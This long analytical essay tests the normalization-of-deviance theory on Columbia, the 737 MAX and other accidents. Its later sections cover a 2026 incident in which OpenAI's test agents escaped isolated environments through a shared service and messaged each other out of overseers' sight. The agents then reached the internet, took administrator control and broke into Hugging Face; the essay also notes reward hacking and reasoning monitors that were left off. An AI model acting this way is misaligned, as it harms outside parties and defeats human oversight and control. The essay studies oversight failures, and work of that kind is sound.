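On October 31, 2002, managers met to approve the next flight. The head of the external tank project told them that foam had never dangerously damaged a shuttle in 112 flights and, wrongly, that the ramp's design had not changed. The record was much weaker evidence than it sounded, because only flights that lost a large piece of the ramp could show whether a shuttle would survive the loss, and his slide counted three of those. Three successes give the same 63% upper bound on the failure rate as Feynman's three engines with cracked blades.

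NASA's safety office added that the ramp had a 99% chance of holding. To get this figure, it counted only flights since the previous known loss and included the right-hand ramp, which had never shed foam. After the accident, the Board had NASA go back through the films and found losses from the left ramp on seven of the 72 flights with usable pictures, or about 10%. NASA flew two missions, the second of them Columbia's, before the tank project was due to explain the October loss. At 10% per flight, the chance that at least one of the two would lose foam from the ramp was 19%.

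Engineers noticed the strike on film the morning after launch, as Spaceflight Now recounts. Some asked the Department of Defense for pictures of the shuttle in orbit, but managers cancelled the request because it had not gone through the proper channels. Managers then asked the engineers analysing the strike to show a "mandatory need" for pictures, which was difficult without the pictures. As on the eve of the Challenger launch, those who feared danger had to prove it. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, repeatedly called foam a maintenance matter. Soon after the accident, the Los Angeles Times' *Scrutiny on NASA Decision Process* quoted the shuttle program's manager, Ron Dittemore, describing the October strike as "a turnaround processing issue", meaning extra repair work between flights.

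The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that the decisions about foam and O-rings had followed identical paths. In both cases, engineers analysed the first incident, found it tolerable and set a precedent, then treated later damage as evidence that the design was behaving as expected. But the Board also found differences. NASA had expected tile damage before the shuttle ever flew and had budgeted for repairs, so foam strikes became part of an existing maintenance problem. Nobody had written a series of increasingly worried memos about foam, as the booster engineers had about O-rings. In 1986, 34 people made the launch decision on a call in one evening, whereas in 2003 engineers at several centres had days to discuss the strike. The extra time did not help them, because managers still controlled whether to request pictures of the shuttle.

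This comparison does not independently support Vaughan's theory, because she largely wrote the chapter it comes from. A footnote in NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) confirms her role. NASA's own classifications are better evidence, because managers wrote them down before the accident and the trend is visible without her theory.

Cost and schedule explain other parts of the story better. The shuttle program's budget had lost 40% of its purchasing power over the previous decade. NASA had also promised to launch Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, on February 19, 2004, which required ten flights in less than 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the date. Senior managers denied that there was undue pressure, but the workforce said there was, and the Board agreed with the workforce.

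The schedule matters most for October 2002. NASA had classified every earlier ramp loss it knew of as an anomaly, which meant that someone had to resolve it or prove it harmless before the next launch. Classifying the October loss the same way could have delayed that launch and put the Node 2 date out of reach. Years of harmless foam strikes explain why the October strike did not frighten managers, but the deadline helps explain why they did not classify the loss as an anomaly. The Board also found that NASA had not followed its own requirements on foam, whereas Vaughan had stressed that the managers of 1986 kept closely to procedure.

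### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia on October 29, 2018, killing 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on March 10, 2019, killing 157. Both aircraft were nearly new 737 MAXs. In each case, a sensor falsely indicated that the nose was too high, and flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed it down.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled with its nose high. Boeing added MCAS, which tilted the horizontal part of the tail, to make the aircraft feel like the older models. In the original design, MCAS worked only in rare high-speed manoeuvres, needed signals from two kinds of sensor and could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after flight tests showed a handling problem at low speed too, Boeing extended MCAS to ordinary low-speed flight, dropped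 one of the two signals and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could also activate again a few seconds after a pilot corrected it.

Boeing kept its assumption that pilots would recognize and counter a false activation within seconds. For decades, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had let manufacturers' employees certify parts of their own designs on its behalf. During the MAX program it delegated more and more of the work to Boeing, eventually including MCAS. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents describing the stronger version. The FAA's flight-test staff knew of the change, but key certification engineers did not, and neither did the officials who decided how much training pilots needed.

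Parts of this match Vaughan's account. The engineers extended a system they already considered safe, so they used the earlier version as the baseline. The split between the FAA's test staff and its certification engineers is a clear case of structural secrecy.

But before the first crash there was no long run of anomalies for people to explain away. The MAX had carried passengers for only 17 months. The nearest thing to a warning came on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, when MCAS misfired and the crew regained control with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. They landed safely, but their maintenance report left out the most alarming details, and the aircraft crashed after taking off the next morning.

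The FAA's conduct after that crash was closer to NASA's. In December 2018, the agency estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It relied on new instructions to pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software, and the second crash happened three months after the estimate.

Commercial pressure explains most of the earlier decisions. Boeing was losing orders to a more efficient Airbus and had promised airlines that pilots of older 737s could switch to the MAX without simulator training. It had agreed to cut the price of each Southwest Airlines aircraft by $1 million if regulators required that training. A congressional investigation found minutes from 2013 in which Boeing employees noted that presenting MCAS as a new function might mean more certification work and training. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice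 Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, although a jury later acquitted the only one charged. Nothing suggests that anyone at Boeing expected a crash. Still, hiding a fact because it would be expensive to disclose is close to the calculated misconduct that Vaughan looked for at NASA and did not find.

A better match outside NASA is the loss of Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 with 14 people aboard. Leaking fuel had reached a hot duct. Human Factors 101's *Normalisation of deviance* (2016) quotes the official review, which found a prevailing attitude that fuel leaks were "an inevitable fact of life". By 1988 the Nimrod fleet was thought to have about 30 leaks a year. But tolerating leaks was only part of the problem. The Journal of Petroleum Technology's *Risk management* begins its list of causes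 with the aircraft's design and later modifications, which allowed fuel to collect near hot pipes.

### What 33 studies show

Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023) made the widest survey of such cases, *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*. They searched four databases in February 2021 and found 147 papers. They excluded papers on other subjects or on industries without physical danger, 20 whose full text they could not get, and four that discussed only the shuttle accidents. Of the 33 that remained, 14 were about healthcare and nine about energy, chemicals and other process industries. The other ten covered rail, aviation, firefighting, food processing or several industries.

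The researchers collected every passage that discussed the idea and sorted them into seven factors: people becoming used to a risk, production pressure, badly designed procedures or workplaces, leadership, culture, a lack of bad consequences, and the quality of the response to early warnings. All seven appeared in every main industry group. But the factor closest to Vaughan's central claim, people becoming used to a risk, appeared in only three of the 14 healthcare papers, compared with eight of the nine on process industries. Production pressure appeared in 11 of the healthcare papers.

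Almost all of this evidence is qualitative. Judging by the list in the review, 13 of the 33 papers are conceptual and argue from theory and examples. Seven are case studies of accidents or failures, five rely on interviewing or observing workers, five analyse incidents or insurance claims, and three review other literature. None followed a group of organizations over time and counted how often a tolerated departure ended in an accident. Sedlar and colleagues did not grade the papers for quality, because the usual tools do not suit conceptual work. A factor that recurs in the review is therefore one that many authors thought important, but it has not necessarily been shown to cause accidents.

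The idea appeals to people in healthcare, but they use it loosely. John Banja, an ethicist at Emory University, applied it to hospitals in *The Normalization of Deviance in Healthcare Delivery* (2010). According to a review by Sedlar and colleagues, he argues that staff say nobody could follow every rule and still get through the work. They justify some shortcuts as sparing patients discomfort, and teach shortcuts to new colleagues, who are in a poor position to object. People who notice a problem may keep quiet because they fear punishment or doubt that anything will change. Other papers in the review describe clinicians who disconnect monitors before a patient has fully woken from anaesthesia, so that the next operation can start sooner.

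In these examples the deviance is in what staff do, whereas at NASA it was in how the hardware performed. Banja's article is also an argument and contains no measurements. Three other healthcare studies in the review analysed a total of 78 malpractice claims, but claim files include only cases in which somebody alleged harm, so they leave out the times staff took the same shortcuts without incident.

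### Cases chosen because they ended badly

The same bias affects the whole literature. Suppose researchers study ten accidents at chemical plants and find that in nine of them the plant had come to tolerate some departure from its safety standard. They can't tell from the ten accident reports alone whether tolerance is linked to accidents, because that also depends on how common it is at plants that had no accident. If 500 of 1,000 plants tolerate such departures, then 1.8% of the tolerant plants had an accident, nine times the 0.2% rate among the strict ones. If 900 of the 1,000 tolerate them, the rate is 1% in both groups, and tolerance makes no difference.

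The Columbia investigators nearly made an error of this type. Five of the seven known losses of foam from the ramp had happened on Columbia, which looked like a pattern that NASA should have noticed. After a long debate, the Board concluded that the pattern probably arose because Columbia had been photographed more often, on 26 of its 28 flights, compared with 14 of 30 for Discovery.

Vaughan's defenders can point out that NASA did not tolerate every anomaly. It stopped flights, sometimes for months, over faulty wiring and over cracks in a support for the shuttle's plumbing, because engineers could easily see how these would destroy a shuttle. It kept flying despite foam and O-ring damage, which seemed minor and recurred with uneventful flights in between. This suggests that a warning's ambiguity matters, which fits the finding by Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley that airlines learned only from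 near misses that looked dangerous. But nobody knows how many of the anomalies NASA accepted as harmless really were harmless.

### Hindsight

Even for a single accident, investigators choose which events to include. Nancy Leveson, in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), points out that nothing fixes where a chain of causes begins, so investigators stop where it suits their purpose. Her example is an American Airlines flight that hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in 1995 after a pilot typed "R" into the navigation computer and selected the wrong radio beacon. An investigator could explain the crash by pointing to the pilot, the crew's failure to check, the charts, the computer's design, the airline's training, the chart company or the lack of an international standard. A researcher looking for drift can likewise search an organization's files and find a series of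 small compromises, because most organizations have made some.

The boundary of safe operation also becomes visible only when someone crosses it, so people may be able to describe an organization as drifting toward it only after an accident.

Vaughan replies that she worked mainly from documents written before the Challenger accident. The Board also tried to see the foam strikes as engineers had seen them at the time. It rejected Feynman's comparison of the shuttle flights to Russian roulette, because players of that game know the next shot may kill them.

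Some of what the theory describes can also be seen in advance. In 1990, nobody knew how much foam would destroy a shuttle, but the written requirement was that the tank shed none. That year, Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fishback estimated that tile damage would destroy a shuttle on about one mission in 1,000, and attributed about 40% of that risk to debris. Their estimate of the risk was probably too low, but they identified the danger without hindsight.

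The written requirement was a poor guide to the boundary of safe operation, though. Debris hit the shuttle on every flight, so NASA had violated the requirement 112 times before Columbia's last mission without losing a shuttle to debris. An inspector who warned of an accident at every violation would have been wrong for more than 20 years. A departure from the standard shows that the original safety argument no longer holds and that someone has to make a new one, but not that an accident is close.

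### Useful shortcuts

Most departures from procedure do no harm, and many help. Sedlar and colleagues cite a study of the oil and gas industry by Bogard and others, who say that shortcuts rarely cause serious problems and often help a company meet its targets. Rules can be outdated, incomplete or impossible to follow. If a barcode scanner on a ward keeps failing, a nurse who waits for it will give medicines late. Several papers in the review treat a widespread workaround as a sign that the procedure or the equipment is at fault, as Rasmussen did. On this view, calling the practice "deviance" blames the worker for bad design.

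The objection is stronger against the loose use of the term than against Vaughan's version, which is about how people judge evidence of danger. A ward that stops using its scanner, checks what errors result and writes a new procedure has adapted. If nobody checks and the practice continues because no patient has died, the ward is relying on the same kind of evidence as NASA did. The two wards may behave identically on any given day, so to tell them apart an observer would have to find out why the staff believe the shortcut is safe.

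In medicine and firefighting, too, following a rule is not always safer than breaking it. Sedlar and colleagues note that in these jobs both delay and haste can kill. A firefighter who stops to put on every piece of protective equipment may reach a trapped person too late.

### Power and money

In the afterword to the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, Perrow argued that Vaughan had blamed culture for what was an exercise of power. In his view, managers at NASA overruled engineers because they could and because the launch served their interests, and explaining the decision by shared beliefs hides who made it and who gained from it.

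The 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, the worst industrial accident in history, is a good example of drift in Rasmussen's sense. Leveson describes how Union Carbide and its Indian subsidiary, under financial and political pressure, shut off refrigeration, put off maintenance and cut staff at the plant. No single decision brought the plant to the boundary of safe operation. But no theory of belief is needed to explain why a company in financial trouble cuts costs, or why the people who lived near the plant had no say.

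Vaughan answers that production pressure was always part of her account. The Board traced both shuttle accidents partly to the White House and Congress, which accepted NASA's ambitious proposals and then strictly limited its budget. It also said that individuals remained accountable, though replacing them would not solve the problem.

The disagreement is about whether the people in charge believed the operation was safe. For Columbia, the best evidence that they did is from after the accident, when the shuttle program's manager still discounted foam as a probable cause. Someone who had knowingly gambled on the foam would have suspected it first. Perrow could answer that people with a deadline find it easy to believe whatever lets them meet it, and that Ham had a direct interest because she was also due to manage the launch of the next mission. For the 737 MAX, the admitted deception favours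 Perrow's view. Vaughan's theory implies that organizations should review evidence better, while Perrow's implies that people who do not profit from the operation should have the power to stop it.

### Industries that became safer

Commercial aviation has become safer over time. If success always bred complacency, the busiest industries should have become more dangerous. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024) estimated in *Airline safety: Still getting better?* that a passenger's risk of being killed fell 39-fold, from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, a period that includes both MAX crashes.

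In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai found that an organization's orbital launches improved more after failures than after successes, and that what it learned from failures faded more slowly. Together with the airline study by Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, this suggests that experience makes an industry safer mainly through failures and visibly dangerous near misses.

The improvement in airline safety is compatible with drift, and it suggests that drift should be worst in organizations with few trials, no peers and rare failures, because they get little of the feedback that made airlines safe. Airlines worldwide make more than 30 million flights a year, so a fault with a one-in-a-million chance of causing an accident on each flight would cause about 30 accidents a year, and every airline could learn from them. The shuttle flew only 113 times in its first 22 years. But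 if the theory allows for both improvement and decline, its proponents need to specify in advance which to expect.

Reports of problems can decline because engineers are fixing faults or because they have grown used to them. Sedlar and colleagues describe a 2013 study by Dillon, Madsen and others, who counted the anomalies reported on shuttle missions before and after each accident. Reports declined as missions accumulated, and the researchers thought engineers had probably stopped regarding some events as anomalies. But engineers evidently did fix faults in the shuttle's main engines, which would also have reduced reports. To tell the two explanations apart, someone would have to check whether each type of event stopped happening, which foam loss did not, or only stopped being reported.

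### What would count against the theory

A fair test of the theory would start with anomalies rather than accidents. Researchers could take every anomaly that a group of airlines, hospitals or launch companies recorded over some years, note which ones each organization fixed and which it accepted, and track the accidents that followed. They would have to compare anomalies that looked similarly serious, since organizations tend to fix the ones that look worst. If accepted anomalies led to no more accidents than fixed ones, tolerating them would be a harmless habit that investigators notice only after disasters.

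Vaughan's account implies that organizations loosen their standards after uneventful operation, even when nobody has learned anything new about the hazard. Evidence that reviewers usually relaxed a limit only after a test designed to find the danger would count against her account, as would evidence that long runs without accidents were followed by tighter limits as often as looser ones. Records showing that managers privately expected harm and went ahead anyway would support Perrow's explanation instead, even if the standards had loosened as Vaughan describes.

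## Warnings at OpenAI before its agents broke into Hugging Face

An AI developer can also see anomalies for weeks before an accident. Between July 11 and 13, 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Agents are AI systems that use tools to take actions over many steps. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, meant these agents to work without internet access or contact with one another. In late May, an OpenAI team had already seen signs of agents getting around both restrictions.

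Most of what is public about those weeks comes from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary for general readers, and a longer technical report published the same day, August 26. OpenAI wrote both after the incident and chose what to include, so they are better evidence of what happened than of what people were thinking at the time. Vaughan, by contrast, could read what NASA's engineers had written before the Challenger accident.

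### From late May to July 21

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI system can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI ran the test with some of its usual safeguards switched off to measure the models' full capabilities. The agents escaped their isolated environments by exploiting weaknesses in a software service that the environments shared.

| Dates | What agents did | What people at OpenAI saw and did |
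|---|---|---|
| May 12–26 | Left messages for one another, then reached the internet | A team saw an agent using the messages and some forbidden internet access |
| June 26–27 | Gained administrator control of the shared service | Responders followed up a monitoring alert and found the messages; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| July 4–7 | Overloaded the service until it failed | Responders opened a security incident on July 5, closed the known way in and rebuilt the service; the evaluations resumed on July 7 |
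| July 8–13 | Regained internet access, set up a new message board and, from July 11, broke into Hugging Face | Nobody detected the break-in |
| July 19–21 | Took control of part of OpenAI's own research systems | Staff investigated an alert, stopped the tests and, on July 21, disclosed OpenAI's part in the break-in |

About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 of them joined the attack. Two staff members of METR, an AI-testing organization, wrote the report with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

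OpenAI discovered its part in the break-in partly by luck. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had broken into its systems, and the next day OpenAI, a customer, asked whether the breach had affected its data. The July 19 alert concerned a separate attack on OpenAI's own systems. Responders investigating it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. If the agents had not also attacked OpenAI's systems, OpenAI might have taken much longer to learn that they had attacked anyone else.

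### Three decisions and Vaughan's five steps

In the cycle Vaughan described at NASA, officials acknowledged a signal of danger, reviewed it, accepted the risk and went on to the next launch. The late-May observations were anomalies, since OpenAI's controls on these environments existed partly to prevent unauthorized internet traffic, but the later steps in the cycle seem not to have followed. OpenAI describes no review or decision, and it does not identify the team or explain what its members thought they had seen. If nobody reviewed the observations, nobody officially accepted the risk, and the episode fits Turner's incubation period better than Vaughan's cycle.

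The June 27 decision comes closest to Vaughan's pattern, because it has all five steps. A monitoring tool flagged unusual scanning inside the research network. Responders investigated, traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run, and found that agents were using the shared service as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that stopping the run "was not required", and the run continued for another week.

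OpenAI has not published the responders' reasons, but a likely one is that the alert seemed to have an innocent explanation. A test that asks agents to hack will produce traffic that resembles hacking, so a responder who traces a scan to such a test may consider the alert explained. NASA's managers were reassured in a similar way when they could call a foam strike "in-family". But the test did not call for messages between agents that were supposed to be working alone. Staff may have recognized this and accepted the anomaly as harmless, or they may have mistaken the messages for part of the test. They also seem to have missed the more serious fact that agents had created administrator accounts on the service the evening before, since OpenAI describes responders finding this kind of access only on July 5.

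By July 5 the service had failed, and this time OpenAI opened a formal security incident. Responders found the administrator access, revoked the agents' credentials, reported the flaw to the service's developer and brought a rebuilt version online the next day. This was a prompt repair of a hacked server, but the evaluations resumed on July 7, and agents regained internet access within about a day.

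The responders had applied a standard meant for servers. Nobody seems to have asked why agents working on separate tasks had begun to cooperate, or whether they would do it again. OpenAI wrote in its summary that the wider implications "were not yet understood". The repair left the causes in place. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Agents were likely to keep getting stuck on them after the repair. The model behind most of the attack had also been in training while the first message board was open, and OpenAI later found that related misconduct had increased during that training. NASA's response to the failed nozzle seal on flight 51-B had been similarly narrow.

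On July 19 and 20, the staff stopped the active ExploitGym runs soon after they began to investigate. By then the agents had taken administrator control of a cluster of OpenAI's computers, which was hard to explain as harmless. US airlines had likewise learned only from the near misses that looked dangerous.

### What the leaders of the response did not know

OpenAI wrote that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents on July 5 were unaware of the message board and its significance. Yet one team had seen the messages in late May, and on-call responders had seen them on June 27. Of Vaughan's three causes, structural secrecy fits this case best. NASA's senior officials knew that the O-rings were being damaged, whereas OpenAI's leaders seem not to have known that the message board existed.

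Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone hid the warnings. The company explains that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognizing it can take specialists from several teams. A security engineer who finds the messages may see a misused server, while a researcher may see a model cheating on its task, and neither has an obvious reason to call the other. However, OpenAI mentions only the leaders in charge of incident response. It does not say whether the leaders in charge of research, whose teams ran the training and the tests, knew more.

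OpenAI had automated monitors that could have closed this gap. Many of its models write out their reasoning before they act, and the monitors read this reasoning in many training runs and in most of its staff's use of coding agents, but OpenAI did not run them on these evaluations. It had a good reason to switch off the filters that block hacking, since they would have hidden what the models could do, but that reason does not apply to a monitor that only reads. The agents' reasoning was often explicit, and one agent's described the attack as "arguably unauthorized".

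OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system in the replay alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents' escape, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This test favours the system, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at spotting the same behaviour. A case in September is somewhat better evidence. When a model reached the internet during training, the system flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

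### Should or could

In its summary, OpenAI wrote that with hindsight some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but the nearly identical sentence in its technical report has "could have". By writing "should", OpenAI conceded that staff fell short of what it expected of them. "Could" means only that events might have gone differently, and leaves open that staff did nothing wrong. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes "could", and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), written for security professionals, quotes "should".

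The difference may be only a matter of drafting, but the summary is also franker elsewhere. It lists weaknesses in how OpenAI escalated early warnings among the causes of the incident.

The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reported that OpenAI "knew in late May" that its models were reaching the internet. One team knew, and much of the current dispute is about whether that means the company knew.

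### Three ways to read the warnings

The case for normalization of deviance here rests on a clear standard, repeated departures from it and work that continued each time. But Vaughan's process also requires people to know about earlier departures. At NASA, reviewers cited the last accepted damage as their reason for accepting the next. If the leaders of the July 5 response had never heard about the messages of May and June, they cannot have used them as a baseline.

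Normalization is more plausible among the lower-level staff who watched models every day. OpenAI describes reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well, as a long-standing problem that affects all the leading models. Researchers who often see models cheat might easily see a message board as just another cheat. But OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it observed, which is evidence against normalization. Without records from the people on call, nobody outside the company can tell whether what happened on June 27 was due to habit or confusion.

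IANS treats the episode as a failure of incident response, and OpenAI's remedies suggest it largely agrees. The company has written clearer rules about when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop or restart a run. For the most severe alerts, it now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, whereas on June 27 the run apparently continued because nobody had made a case for stopping it.

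This reading is compatible with Vaughan's, since a poor escalation process is a common cause of structural secrecy. The two differ on how hard the problem is to fix. A rule for whom to call should be enough if staff simply lacked one, but staff who had come to see escaping agents as routine would see little reason to use it.

OpenAI has also described the attack as the first known case in which a group of automated agents went on the offensive without authorization. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, as saying it "felt very weird and unprecedented". Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026), a Spanish-language report on a New York conference, recounts that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the incident a complete mistake and recalled a message from a security team member who had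 seen nothing like it in his career. On this view, staff had no settled standard to depart from.

OpenAI had no rule for what to do when separate agents cooperated, but it did have a rule that they should not reach the internet, and a team had watched them break it. An attack by hundreds of agents was new in July, but agents had already talked to each other and gotten online before then.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, take a position between these readings. They note that many security practitioners blame the company for neglecting basic precautions, while the AI safety community mostly sees a failure of alignment, meaning that the models pursued things their developers did not intend. Kapoor and Narayanan think known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the break-in, which weakens novelty as an excuse. But they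 do not consider controlling agents a solved problem, and they expect it to need steady investment as agents improve. They admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and they want standards for how AI companies govern themselves as well as better tools.

The evidence better supports a failure to escalate, which OpenAI has admitted, than a gradual change of beliefs, which nobody has documented. All three readings also start from a case that ended badly. On-call staff at a company this size probably dismiss many alerts correctly, and nobody has published how many alerts like the one on June 27 led to nothing.

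### The review, the outside investigation and the lawsuit

METR and Redwood's investigation cannot settle the question, because it was not meant to examine the human decisions. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set June 26 to July 13 as the period for them to cover. The earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's own investigation process were outside their scope. They did find that more than 50 agents were using the new message board within hours of the first message on July 8, so there was plenty to notice in the three days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

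OpenAI said in August that it was still reviewing the practices that had shaped its detection and response before the incident. It does not appear to have published the results of that review.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. He alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, CBS News reports. He blamed an internal culture that puts growth ahead of safety, and called the break-in one of "80 known incidents". His office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

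These allegations mix two explanations. In Vaughan's account, people miss signs of danger, whereas knowingly testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards is closer to the behavior of an amoral calculator. The claim about growth alleges production pressure, and OpenAI's two documents contain little that would confirm or refute it. They give the technical reasons for running the tests with fewer safeguards but do not discuss deadlines or who wanted the results.

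*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. Altman, who also rejects the state's account, argued at the New York conference that some risks emerge only when a system is used in the real world. This is a weak defence of the decisions in May and June, because the warnings then came from OpenAI's own test environments. The lawsuit could reveal what the two documents omit, including what the on-call staff wrote on June 27 when they advised letting the run continue.

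## Whether AI developers' safety standards loosen after uneventful releases

The warnings at OpenAI span about ten weeks, too short a time to show whether AI developers relax their standards over years of releases without a disaster. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that AI companies are already drifting as NASA did, and they propose a way to check.

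### Four mechanisms

One comparison of the Challenger launch, the accident at Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX crashes identified four mechanisms behind them: production pressure, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy and the erosion of independent oversight. According to the same comparison, the leading AI companies now show all four.

The production pressure comes from competition between companies and between the United States and China. Barkett and colleagues argue that a test that might delay a release looks like an obstacle, so people who urge caution have to win an argument against people who want speed. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic and resigned in February 2026, described constant "pressures to set aside what matters most", according to a Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint. The column also gives an outside firm's estimate that 373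 of more than 11,000 employees at four AI companies, or about 3%, work full time on safety. Three of the companies called the figure too low but did not give another, and a single estimate cannot show whether the share is rising or falling.

False assurance is the mechanism closest to Vaughan's account. Barkett and colleagues claim that each generation of models released without a catastrophe leads people to accept more risk in the next. This is also the least documented of their four claims. They cite a 2021 report for it, which predates ChatGPT and so cannot show how companies reacted to the releases since.

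Safety researchers who resigned and said publicly that their companies put products first have been cited as evidence of structural secrecy. But a researcher who resigns for that reason is usually describing a disagreement with managers who had heard the concerns, whereas at NASA senior officials had not heard the engineers' concerns.

Barkett and colleagues note that AI companies define, run and enforce their own safety tests, much as Boeing's employees certified parts of the 737 MAX for the regulator. The comparison is fair for self-certification, but aviation had a strong regulator that delegated its work, while AI has never had such a regulator.

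Barkett and colleagues concede that "consistency is not proof", since the same resignations and rule changes would appear at companies learning under difficult conditions. They add that an engineer could measure the erosion of an O-ring, while it is often unclear whether a model's odd behaviour is an anomaly.

One test uses companies' published revisions to their safety rules. If companies are learning, revisions should follow new information about safety. If they are normalizing deviance, revisions should follow competitive events, the wording should grow more permissive, and provisions for matching rivals should become more entrenched.

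The timing of a revision to a company's safety rules is weak evidence that competitors influenced it, because rivals release models so often. Suppose three rivals each release a major model every three months, at unrelated times. The chance that at least one of them did so in the month before any given date is 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%, so most revisions would come within a month after a competitor's release even if competitors had no influence on them. The company's stated reasons, and whether the rules became looser or stricter, are better evidence.

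### Anthropic's rules from 2023 to 2026

Safety frameworks are published rules in which AI developers tie a model's dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Anthropic (2023), the company that makes the Claude models, published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. A model that substantially raised the risk of a catastrophe through misuse, for example by helping people make biological weapons, belonged in ASL-3. Anthropic promised to test its models regularly and to pause if one came close to a level for which it had no safeguards ready. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement on British government proposals, the company called this promise to pause perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

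Anthropic had revised the policy eight times by July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of the versions and its reasons. Five of the changes that made a rule easier to meet were these:

| Date | Old rule | New rule | Reason given | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Test for dangerous capabilities at least every three months | Every six months | The deadlines produced rushed tests | Anthropic had finished its latest tests three days late |
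| October 2024 | Set warning tests to trigger early, with a buffer of six times the effective computing power | Estimate informally how far a model is from danger | Nobody can yet measure such a buffer reliably | Anthropic had not designed one set of tests to establish the buffer |
| March 2025 | Define the ASL-4 tests before training an ASL-3 model | Reconsider all thresholds at each upgrade of safeguards | Dangerous capabilities do not come in neat levels | Anthropic was about two months from activating ASL-3 |
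| May 2025 | ASL-3 security need not stop highly sophisticated insiders working for a state | It need not stop any sophisticated or state-controlled insider | Few employees could steal a model, and misuse would come mostly from users | Anthropic activated ASL-3 later that month |
| February 2026 | No training or release without adequate safeguards | A promise to delay only in certain competitive situations | A company that paused alone would let careless rivals set the pace | Anthropic was finding it harder to show that its models were below a threshold |

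Anthropic made the two changes of October 2024 after looking for its own lapses. It found four and judged that all of them posed minimal risk. In two cases it then changed the rule to fit what its staff had done. The three-day delay was trivial, and one thorough test may well be worth more than two rushed ones. Anthropic also kept its rule to test after every fourfold increase in effective computing power. Even so, it doubled an interval because its staff had overrun it, and maintenance intervals at Alaska Airlines grew in the same way, with a sensible reason for each extension.

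The same version made another rule stricter. Anthropic had relied on tests specified in advance, but now it required staff to make a positive argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. If they could not, they had to treat the model as though it had crossed the threshold. This puts the burden of proof on those who say a model is safe, whereas in the teleconference before the Challenger launch it fell on those who said launching was unsafe.

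Anthropic applied that principle in May 2025, when it activated ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4, its most capable model at the time. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it was sometimes unsure whether a model had passed a threshold, and in those cases it applied the safeguards as a precaution. By February 2026, its models were passing most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could not make a strong claim that the risk was low, though the results did not prove that it was high. An organization that had grown used to the danger would probably have found such results reassuring.

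### What rivals may excuse

Anthropic wrote in a 2023 footnote that other companies' dangerous models would not justify making its own dangerous, because it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom". It said it would loosen its rules substantially only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state rushing toward a catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments.

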